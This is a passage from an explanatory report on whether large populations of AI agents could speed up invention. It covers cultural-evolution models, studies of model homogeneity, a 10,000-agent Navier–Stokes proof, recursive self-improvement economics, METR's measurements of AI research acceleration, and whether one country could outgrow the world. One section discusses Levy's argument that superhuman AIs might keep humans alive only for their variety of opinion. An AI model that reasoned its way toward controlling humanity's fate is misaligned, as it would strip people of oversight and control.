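Most importantly, the effective population of inventors may be far smaller than the number of agents, because only agents that share their findings on a problem count as one population. A hundred million agents working on separate private tasks resemble the thousand valleys that never trade. For example, an agent that repairs a bank's software normally shares nothing about the repair with agents at other companies, and the bank would object if it did.

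### Skills that can be copied exactly

People can share ideas more easily than skills. But an AI model's skills are in its weights, the numbers set by training, and anyone who has the weights file can copy it perfectly. This makes AI skill nearly nonrival, although every running copy still needs a chip.

This removes the main danger in Henrich's model of Tasmania, where learners usually fall short of the expert they copy. If every learner starts at the expert's level, the transmission loss is zero and his formula becomes

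change in average skill = b ln N

where N is the number of learners and b measures how much their attempts differ. The result is positive for any group of two or more, so there is no critical number below which a skill declines. Ten instances can preserve a difficult skill as well as ten million can. So can a file that nobody is running, as long as somebody keeps it and has hardware that can read it.

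However, exact copying applies only to what is already in the weights. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, points out that a model's weights usually stay fixed while it works. Anything an agent discovers therefore has to be stored outside the model, for example in notes or code, until a company trains a new model on it. One agent can give another its complete record, but a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so agents on long projects have to rely on summaries, which leave things out. Transmission loss should be negligible for skills acquired in training and larger for what agents learn while working.

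The study tested whether agents could build on such records. Its agents, run by language models, lived on a simulated grid where they gathered food, talked, reproduced and died. They could also write texts that stayed on the grid after their deaths. Later agents extended these texts into branching lines of work. The agents also divided up tasks, developed norms of cooperation and tried to set up governments. The researchers found that lasting texts supported more complex behaviour. This shows that populations of language models can accumulate a simple form of culture, but not that larger populations accumulate more. A language model also did much of the analysis, and it might have classed as institutions behaviour that human anthropologists would describe more modestly.

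### The same weights and similar ideas

The remaining term in the formula, b ln N, depends on how much the instances' attempts vary. If all instances made the same attempt, b would be zero and a million instances would achieve no more than one. In practice, their attempts differ because models generate text partly at random and users give them different instructions.

The best of N attempts exceeds the average by b ln N, where b measures how much the attempts vary. If b is half as large for AI instances as for people, the best of N instances exceeds their average by only as much as the best of √N people exceeds theirs.

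| Variation among instances, compared with people | 1,000 instances are equivalent to | 1,000,000 instances are equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1,000 people | 1,000,000 people |
| Half | 32 people | 1,000 people |
| A quarter | 6 people | 32 people |
| A tenth | 2 people | 4 people |

The table assumes that the average instance is as good as the average person. A better model can make up for low variation among instances. With a tenth of the human variation, a million instances would match the best of 1,000 people if the average instance stood 5.5b above the average person, where b measures the variation among people. A company in that position would gain more from improving its model than from running more copies.

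Nobody has measured b for research, but researchers have measured how similar language models' answers are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers fell into two groups, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. They also found that, across a wide range of open-ended requests, each model repeated itself and different models gave very similar answers, so mixing models from several companies may add less variety than one would expect.

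Models also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

Shared errors make it less useful for instances to check one another's work. Suppose three instances check a calculation and accept the majority's verdict, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, however many instances check.

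These measurements probably exaggerate the problem for research. Requests for a metaphor tend to produce obvious answers, and many people would also say that time is a river. In a project lasting days, however, a small difference in the first hour can lead two agents to different articles, experiments and dead ends. Operators can add variety by giving agents different starting points or, as in *TerraLingua*, different personalities. But *TerraLingua* also describes keeping behaviour diverse as a recurring difficulty in simulated societies of language models.

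When people and AI create things together, their work can also drift towards the same themes. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) studied 130,882 images from 368 "remix parties" on the website Artbreeder. Each party began with one picture, which users altered and combined using AI image generators. As a party went on, the images became simpler and more alike, converging on subjects such as steampunk scenes and alien architecture. Images from parties with more participants were more novel but less complex.

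The effects of party size were tiny, though. A party one standard deviation larger produced images that were 0.022 standard deviations more novel and 0.045 less complex. Youngblood and colleagues suspect that larger parties simplify images because they have longer chains of remixes. Their estimates offer little direct support for this, since an image further down a chain was very slightly more complex than expected from its parents. The study also cannot separate the generators' influence from human taste, because people chose which images to remix. Combining two very different images gave more novel results than combining similar ones, but using more images gave less novel results.

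### Who should tell whom

Instances can exchange long documents in seconds, which can both help and hinder invention. Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups missed discoveries that partly separated ones made, and language models appear to behave similarly. *TerraLingua* cites earlier work in which groups of language models innovated most when only some members were connected. Fast communication makes it harder to keep pursuing several lines of work, since thousands of agents reading the same notes may all follow the first promising lead.

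Seas, deserts or languages have usually divided human societies by accident, whereas a company can divide its AI agents on purpose and change the divisions at any time. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026) investigated how many more discoveries a group could make with good sharing rules. They used a game based on Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine elements to discover new ones. For example, water and fire make steam. The game has 720 elements. Ten simulated agents started with water, fire, earth and air and had 150 turns each. The score was the number of different elements the whole group found.

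In the main experiment the agents were programs that imitate how people choose combinations. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, instead wrote the rules, as short programs, that decided which agent should receive which information. Over 200 rounds it proposed rules and revised those that scored better. The researchers ran this search five times and compared the winning rules with standard arrangements, which ranged from no sharing, through fixed pairs and pairs with occasional visitors, to a steady supply of random information from the rest of the group. The five winning rules beat the best standard arrangement by 33 per cent on average, and the best of them beat it by 37 per cent.

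They did so by taking account of what each agent already knew. One simple rule sends a recipe only to agents that lack one of its ingredients, and shares more after the group makes a discovery and less when the group is stuck. When the researchers kept the timing and recipients of every message but picked the contents at random, the advantage disappeared. The rules also worked with other kinds of agent and in other versions of the game, in tests that included groups of 6 and 20 and agents run by a language model.

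An operator can search the files of a thousand AI agents and send each one what it needs, whereas no manager can look up everything that a thousand employees know. Agents connected this way might form a much better collective brain than the same number of people.

However, the game favours this result because it rewards a group for finding many different things, so duplicated effort counts for nothing, whereas a company may want one good product. Colas and colleagues also limited every agent to 20 pieces of information per turn, to imitate human attention, which makes careful selection more valuable. A model that can read far more might need less help. Results from groups of 6 to 20 agents are also weak evidence about a million agents, just as results from groups of 16 students are weak evidence about a nation.

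### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

A much larger group of agents has solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, a point where the speed becomes infinite, within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. An internal OpenAI system produced the proof, together with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. It took about 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Leiphone's *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题* describes their work as a loop of constructing, correcting and verifying.

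Together the agents worked for 880,000 hours, which would take one agent working without a break about 100 years. Running them in parallel shortened a century of work to four days only if m, the exponent for duplicated effort in Jones's equation, is 1, so that ten thousand agents produce ten thousand times as much as one. If m is 0.5, they produce only a hundred times as much, and one agent could have matched them in about a year. If a single agent found the decisive idea and the others contributed nothing, that agent might have taken 88 hours alone. One successful run is consistent with all of these possibilities. To distinguish them, OpenAI would have to give the same model similar problems with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents and compare the times.

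The agents also did not invent everything themselves. They started from centuries of human mathematics and may have had more recent help. In September 2026, Live Science reported the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, a crucial idea came from outside the 10,000 agents, and the collective brain that solved the problem included human competitors as well as the agents.

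In November 2026 Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which Terence Tao described in a post that month. It doesn't need the smooth outside force on the fluid that OpenAI's proof allows, so two people and their AI tools went further on this question than the large run had. Their tools may also have involved many instances, so this is not a clean comparison between a small group and a large one. But it suggests that the choice of approach mattered as well as the number of agents.

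The run does show that thousands of agents can succeed on one problem despite being similar and hard to coordinate. Mathematics suits such a population unusually well because agents need no laboratory, can copy a partial proof exactly and can have a machine check each step. Shared errors do much less harm when Lean rejects them. In Henrich's terms, the agents could identify the best attempt with near certainty, which human apprentices rarely can. Agents designing a drug or a school curriculum would have no equally quick and reliable test, so a mistake that seemed right to all of them could spread through the whole group.

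### Would AIs need people for their variety?

Long before such runs were possible, the philosopher Levy (2016) used the theory of cumulative culture to argue that superhuman AI would be less dangerous than many people feared. His paper, *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, discusses the "singularity", an explosive growth in machine intelligence after which AIs might control humanity's fate. Levy thinks human success depends much more on culture than on intelligence, and that people expect more intelligent machines to dominate us because they misunderstand why humans are powerful.

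He supports this with the fates of European explorers. In 1846 two well-equipped British ships became trapped in ice at King William Island in the Arctic, and every member of the expedition died, though the Netsilik Inuit considered the island rich in resources. Roald Amundsen survived two winters there half a century later because the Netsilik taught him how. In Australia, members of the Burke and Wills expedition of 1861 saw Aboriginal people grind the seeds of the nardoo plant for food. They ground the seeds too but didn't roast them first, and eating them this way depleted their vitamin B and probably hastened their deaths. In both places, intelligent adults could not work out in a few months what the local people had learned over generations.

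So a highly intelligent machine without a culture might be surprisingly weak. Levy accepts that AIs could develop a culture, and that it might improve faster than ours, but he argues that they would need a variety of opinions. People are biased towards their own theories and good at finding faults in other people's, so a group with different opinions examines every theory thoroughly. A group that agrees too much drifts into groupthink. AIs could try to simulate a range of opinions, but it might be more efficient to use the range that already exists among humans. They would therefore have a reason to keep us alive and in good enough conditions to go on thinking.

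Language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, so they start with a large share of human culture, contrary to the first half of this argument. Levy foresaw that AIs might read our books, but replied that in a changing world they would also have to keep adding to what they had read. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that agents can now do so, at least in mathematics. They still lack knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, a model that had read only the explorers' notes would have made the same mistake with the nardoo.

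Levy's claim about variety has held up better. It agrees with the experiments on partly connected groups and with the higher rate of patents in American counties with more varied surnames. The similarity of models' answers also strengthens it, because it suggests that AI populations lack variety and cannot get it just by adding models from other companies. But people are only one possible source of variety. Operators can also separate teams of agents, give them different evidence or make some of them try things at random. We don't yet know whether any of these methods can match real human disagreement, though experiments could test this. If one can, Levy's reason for AIs to keep humans no longer holds.

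Even if human variety remained useful, AIs might not need many humans. In Henrich's formula, the benefit of population size grows with ln N, where N is the number of people. This is 6.9 for a thousand people and 22.8 for eight billion, so a thousand people would supply about 30 per cent of the benefit of all eight billion, and a million would supply 60 per cent. The formula is a crude guide to the value of different points of view, and a thousand people chosen for their differences might do better. People would also have to stay different from the AIs and keep up with them well enough to contribute. Levy hopes we would learn from the AIs' inventions, but the more people learn from the same few models, the less variety they have to offer.

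Being useful is also weak protection. Plant breeders store the seeds of wheat's wild relatives for the genes they might supply, but farmers still plough up the land where these plants grow. Levy does not regard his argument as decisive, and concedes that AIs might succeed without a varied culture or might simulate variety better than people supply it.

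## How much faster could AI numbers make invention?

Suppose companies made AI agents as varied as human researchers and as good at research, and the agents raised the number of inventors a hundredfold. The models of Kremer, Jones and Henrich would predict very different increases in the pace of invention. The predictions change again if the agents' inventions lead to more and better agents, which then invent more. Some economists think this feedback could make growth keep speeding up. Others expect a few slow steps, such as experiments and approvals, to hold back the whole process. Companies and independent evaluators have begun to measure AI's effects, mostly on AI research itself.

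### A hundredfold increase in three models

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. For Jones's equation, it uses his value of one-third for m/(1 − f), where m describes how much additional researchers contribute when many work at once, and f describes how past discoveries affect new ones.

| Model | Effect of 100 times as many inventors | Is the faster pace permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| Kremer | Technology grows 100 times as fast | Yes |
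| Jones | Technology ends up 4.6 times as advanced | No |
| Henrich | Each round of learning gains an extra 4.6b | Yes |

The two figures of 4.6 match by coincidence. One is the cube root of 100 and the other is its natural logarithm.

Kremer's simple equation assumes no duplicated effort and no diminishing returns to research. With diminishing returns, as in Jones's equation, the enlarged research force can eventually only maintain the old rate of growth. In Henrich's formula, only the best attempt in each round counts, and the best of a million attempts is not much better than the best of ten thousand.

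The boost in Jones's model fades, but it would still be very large. In the earlier example, m is 1, f is −2, and knowledge grows by 1 per cent a year. In the ten years after a hundredfold increase in their number, researchers would make about 120 years' worth of progress at the old pace. By then knowledge would be growing by less than 4 per cent a year, and the rate would still be falling. If m is 0.5 and f is −0.5, which fits the American data equally well, the final gain is the same, but the first ten years bring only about 64 years' worth of progress.

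Henrich's formula gives the gain per round, so the pace of invention also depends on how long a round takes. AI agents lose almost nothing when they copy skills in their weights, and without that loss, going from 10,000 agents to a million raises the gain per round by only 50%. But a human generation lasts about 25 years, while agents might compare results and start again after 25 days, which would fit 365 rounds into one human generation. If Henrich's model is right, the speed of AI agents matters much more than their number.

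Henrich's model fits best when all the agents are looking for one proof, because only the best attempt counts. If they work on thousands of separate problems, most of them can contribute something, which is closer to Kremer's model.

### When inventions produce more inventors

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) gave an early and detailed account of the feedback. Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could restore the loop between ideas and population that the demographic transition broke in about 1880, because a richer society can build more AI systems even if its people don't have more children.

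The argument also follows from the nonrivalry of ideas, because doubling ideas along with every other input more than doubles output. Nobody can manufacture workers, so economies have never been able to double every input at will. If AI systems could do workers' jobs, factories could produce every input except land and raw materials.

Davidson defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. The economy would then double in less than three years, compared with 23 years at today's rate of about 3 per cent. He concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible because the number of human researchers may stop growing.

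Part of his case is historical. World output grew by about 0.03 per cent a year in 5000 BC, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent soon after 1900. His colleague David Roodman fitted a curve to figures like these, and the curve reaches infinity by 2047. But estimates of output before modern times are mostly population estimates multiplied by an income near subsistence, so they share the faults of Kremer's population figures. The argument from feedback doesn't depend on the ancient data and is more convincing.

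### The condition for accelerating growth

Feedback does not always make growth accelerate. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the amount of AI labour, L, depends on the level of technology, A, so that L = cA^k, where c is a constant. If k is 1, doubling the level of technology doubles the labour. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

growth rate of A = δ(cA^k)^m / A^(1−f) = δc^m A^(mk+f−1)

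Growth accelerates if the exponent on A is above zero, which means that

mk + f > 1

In words, each improvement has to bring in more than enough extra AI research to offset the greater difficulty of the next one. If the left side equals 1, growth is steady, and if it is less than 1, growth slows even though AI keeps improving AI.

The answer varies widely between fields, judging by estimates from Bloom and his colleagues. With m at 1, each doubling of chip density has to bring more than 1.15 times as much AI labour, which seems easy, since chips twice as good might run twice as many agents. For the American economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity has to bring more than eight times as much. Several improvements can combine to produce increases of that size. If a country has twice as much money to spend on AI, each dollar buys twice as much computing power, and each chip runs twice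 as many agents, the country gets eight times the labour. Chips and AI software have improved much faster than productivity in general.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), economists who study how AI capabilities feed back into further improvements in AI, apply the same reasoning to AI research. They measure algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power a developer needs to train a model to a given level. The computing power needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 on one measure fell 700-fold by 2026, halving about every nine months.

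In their basic model, greater efficiency affects the discovery of further improvements in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI models more capable, which helps with the search. They express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. If A is now efficiency, C is capabilities and Ȧ is the flow of new improvements, progress accelerates by itself when

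ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Here ε(Ȧ,C), for example, is the percentage rise in new improvements when capabilities rise by 1 per cent. Suppose the direct effect, ε(Ȧ,A), is 0.4, and a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5 per cent. If a 1 per cent rise in capabilities brings 1 per cent more improvements, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9 and the acceleration dies out. If it brings 1.4 per cent more, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.1 and progress keeps speeding up with the same staff and computers. The elasticities can change, so a period of acceleration may end.

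Several technologies may pass the threshold together when none would alone. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed a general theory of technologies that improve one another, including the economic loop in which higher output pays for more investment. In a simple case, AI does all the research on two technologies, software and chips, and its labour doubles whenever either becomes twice as good. Growth then accelerates if the two fields' values of m/(1 − f) add up to more than 1. Values of 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips would be enough, though neither field could sustain an acceleration by itself.

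These thresholds assume that AI can do every part of the research, and replacing 90 per cent of the researchers' work might have a far smaller effect. In their 2023 review, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They judged such growth plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but thought high confidence was not justified. Their main doubts concerned regulation, physical bottlenecks, the speed of automation and how valuable superhuman abilities would be.

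### Why many economists doubt that growth will explode

Economists who find explosive growth unlikely usually start by pointing out that income per person in the leading countries has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, telephones and computers all made inventors more productive during that time, but none caused a lasting acceleration. In a survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90 per cent likely that average growth in income per person would stay below 5 per cent a year until 2100. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts were given no information about advanced AI and were not asked about explosive growth. They rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10.

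Diminishing returns explain part of the record, and because of them AI labour might only replace the growth in human researchers that is now ending. Cunningham and colleagues add that past studies of software and AI algorithms found returns too low for the direct effect alone to accelerate progress.

A bottleneck is an input that limits output however much labour is added elsewhere. Aghion, Jones and Jones argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on essential things that are hard to improve. Machines, for example, made American farmers so productive that agriculture now accounts for only about 1 per cent of the economy. Doubling farm productivity again would free only about half a per cent of the country's resources, because people don't want to eat twice as much. If AI makes thinking very cheap, thinking may also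 shrink to a small share of the economy, and growth will depend on whatever is still expensive.

Computing power is one such input. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms have so far depended on ever larger amounts of computing, and shortages of electricity or capital could slow its growth. Data could also run short, though most algorithmic progress may let developers get more from existing data. People may still have to choose which problems are worth pursuing. Governments could slow the use of AI even if the technical conditions for an acceleration are met.

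### Nine fast steps and one slow one

Suppose a research project has ten steps, done one after another, and each takes a day. AI can speed up nine of them, but the tenth is an experiment that has to run for a full day.

| Speed-up of nine steps | Length of project | Speed-up of whole project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 days | None |
| 2 times | 5.5 days | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.9 days | 5.3 times |
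| 100 times | 1.09 days | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 1 day | 10 times |

Once the other nine steps run a hundred times faster, the experiment takes up 92 per cent of the project's time, and speeding those steps up further makes almost no difference. If the experiment had taken five of the original ten days, the project could never go more than twice as fast. This bottleneck stops a feedback loop between AI and research from accelerating without limit, because each improvement in AI speeds up research less than the last.

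This is a strong argument, but the ceiling may be high. A tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of research into a year. Agents could look for a shorter experiment, or use a simulation to decide which experiments to skip. If they could get the same result from half as many experiments, the ceiling would double. If the tenth step is only waiting, a laboratory with enough equipment can run many projects at once. The number of finished projects could then rise a hundredfold, although each would still take at least a day.

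A shortage of equipment is more serious than a wait, and AI laboratories are short of computing power for experiments. Much then depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard equation for research output, Y, from experimental computing, E, and research labour, L, is

Y = (½E^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If E stays the same and L rises a hundredfold, the results are as follows.

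| σ | Research output with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times as much | 2 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | No limit |
| 2 | 30 times as much | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, which measures how easily labour can replace computing, from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model implied that labour could replace computing fairly easily, but another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the largest models, implied that it could not. The data cover only four companies and end before agents did much of the work, so they cannot show which result is right.

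Two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In a note for METR (2026), they write that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated whether AI research had reached their threshold. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, that makes research 2.4 times as productive, while the threshold requires 4 times. By this estimate, AI does speed up AI research, but not enough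 for progress to sustain its own acceleration. The researchers add that the effect has been getting stronger, and METR's note describes the calculation as very loose.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, gives a more direct measurement. It estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers had access to internal data and, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen of its staff.

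METR's researchers guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

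This is the best evidence so far for strong feedback, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how the researchers weighed it. AI progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI labour. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

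Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling of the pace is not enough to show whether it will compound. Suppose the pace has just doubled, and the next doubling requires as much progress as two years used to bring, which takes one year at the new pace. If every later doubling requires the same amount of progress, the later doublings take six months, then three, and so on, and the pace becomes infinite within two years. If each doubling requires twice as much progress as the last, the pace doubles once a year. If each requires four times as much, the doublings take one year, then two, then four, so the pace doubles less and less often.

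Cotra also thinks Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said only that it might imminently meet the threshold, in a filing from early November that Cotra quotes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

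### Agent activity and research output

Figures for how much work AI agents do are larger than figures for how much faster research goes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day that its researchers worked. Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this measures running time, not discoveries. OpenAI itself expected overall progress to lag behind such measures because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still chose the company's research priorities and judged the results.

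In a second report with the same main title, published in November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 per cent of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved checking on model training, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

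These figures give some support to both sides. Suppose all of a researcher's work consisted of such tasks, the agents' successes took no time, and people had to do everything else at the old speed. Research would go 1.3 times as fast with 23 per cent of the work gone, and 1.9 times as fast with 46 per cent gone. At present, therefore, failures would keep research below twice its old speed. But the speed would be 10 times the old one at 90 per cent, and 20 times at 95 per cent. If agents keep improving, most of the acceleration would come as their success rate approached 100 per cent, so slow progress now is weak evidence of slow progress later. The real gain is probably smaller, because researchers tend to give agents the tasks that suit them, and somebody has to check the results.

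Code is another doubtful measure. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, does not conclude that they did eight times as much research, but he calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, provided that a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. A commenter on Kwa's post argues that if researchers used to spend half their time on other work, and every project still needs the same mix of coding and other work, the number of projects and the amount of useful code could at most double, even if coding took no time. An eightfold increase then means that people are using code in place of other work, or that much of the extra code is worth less.

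The same limit would apply to software outside the AI companies. Suppose coding is 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and testing, design and decisions make up the rest. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, releases become only 1.3 times as frequent. Even if coding took no time, releases would be only 56 per cent more frequent.

Even if progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, invention in the rest of the economy may not speed up as much. METR's estimate comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could improve quickly at such tasks, including some kinds of AI research, without improving as much at the wider range of work the economy needs. AI research also happens inside computers, where agents can start an experiment and read the result themselves. In other fields, they may have to wait for a crop to grow or a patient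 to recover. If a new drug takes ten years to develop, including seven years of trials with patients, unlimited AI labour could remove at most the other three years, making development only 1.4 times as fast. A country could test more drugs at once, but only if it had enough patients and doctors for the trials.

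## Would the gap last? Diffusion between those with and without AI populations

If AI speeds up invention first in a few companies in one or two countries, everyone else will fall behind unless they can copy the leaders. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, from January 2026, examines whether AI could repeat what happened in the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the rest. This gap would be between people with large populations of AI agents and people without them. Giving every country the same models would close it, but another gap could still open between AI systems and humanity as a whole if agents made discoveries that no human could understand.

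### Could a leader outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson considers the gap between countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and when two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. He thinks this could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do people's mental and physical work. More output would again lead to more labour, which would raise output further, so larger economies would grow faster and an early lead would widen.

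His illustration uses the same hyperbolic curve as Kremer's model, with output in place of population:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k is a constant. Suppose a leader starts with 60 per cent of world output and grows by 3 per cent a year. A follower with the other 40 per cent has the same k, so its growth starts at 2 per cent a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share |
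|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The leader's curve reaches infinity a few months after the last row, so nobody should take the final figures literally. But most of the change in shares comes from the last few doublings, and the argument holds only if growth becomes very fast before it stops accelerating.

Davidson then objects to his own argument on the grounds that countries trade, so the largest trading bloc would grow fastest, rather than the largest country. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if the other three-quarters traded freely with one another, they would outgrow it. A leader therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with partners. The United States and its allies already have that much. Davidson also thinks a lead in AI could take the United States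 alone past half, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 per cent of the total. But Britain's history also suggests that such a lead may not last, since other countries copied its machines and the American economy was larger than Britain's by the end of the nineteenth century.

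No country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to reinvent them. Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third. If output then doubled every year, the leader would recover in about 19 months. He thinks a government might accept that temporary loss in exchange for lasting dominance.

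Partners might also hesitate to join a bloc because a smaller bloc could later exclude them. If 51 of 100 equal members can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a national government could prevent a split. His reply is more convincing for a single country than for an alliance, but only an alliance has more than half of world output today.

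### Diffusion as the main obstacle

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection, because others can copy what the leader has to discover. When OpenAI announced o1, an early reasoning model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Anyone who can buy a robot can also take it apart, so a government that wanted to prevent copying would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad.

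Those sales could be very large, because AI labour is worth most when combined with factories, materials and workers, and most of these are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AIs telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Each generation of robots would build the next in the same place, so much of the new industry would grow abroad.

He concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try.

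A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could stay ahead even after others had copied all its technology. But if countries claimed resources in space in proportion to their output, their shares of total output would stay the same.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, which he calls unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. If it then owned a trillion dollars' worth of machines and buildings that could double every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months, more than the $400 trillion or so in the rest of the world. With yearly doubling, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years, and rivals would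 probably have good AI long before that.

Even a huge economic gap might not let one country dominate another. In a published exchange with Davidson, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out that the American economy is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to a country with nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that such a lead would eventually bring technology that could disable an opponent's weapons, which is possible but is a further assumption.

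### Would copying keep up?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks Davidson gives diffusion too much weight. He argues that people leak secrets, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AIs sped up invention a hundredfold, a rival's engineers would still need months or years to work out how a new product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. He also expects fewer leaks, because AIs would replace the employees who now know the secrets. He thinks a company could stop its AIs from leaking more easily than it could stop a whole industry of people.

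Suppose a follower takes the same path as the leader, always six months behind, and the leader's pace doubles every six months. The gap between them is whatever the leader achieved in the last six months, so it also doubles every six months.

| Six-month period | Leader's pace (old pace = 1) | Leader's lead, in years of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Before the acceleration | 1 | 0.5 |
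| First | 2 | 1 |
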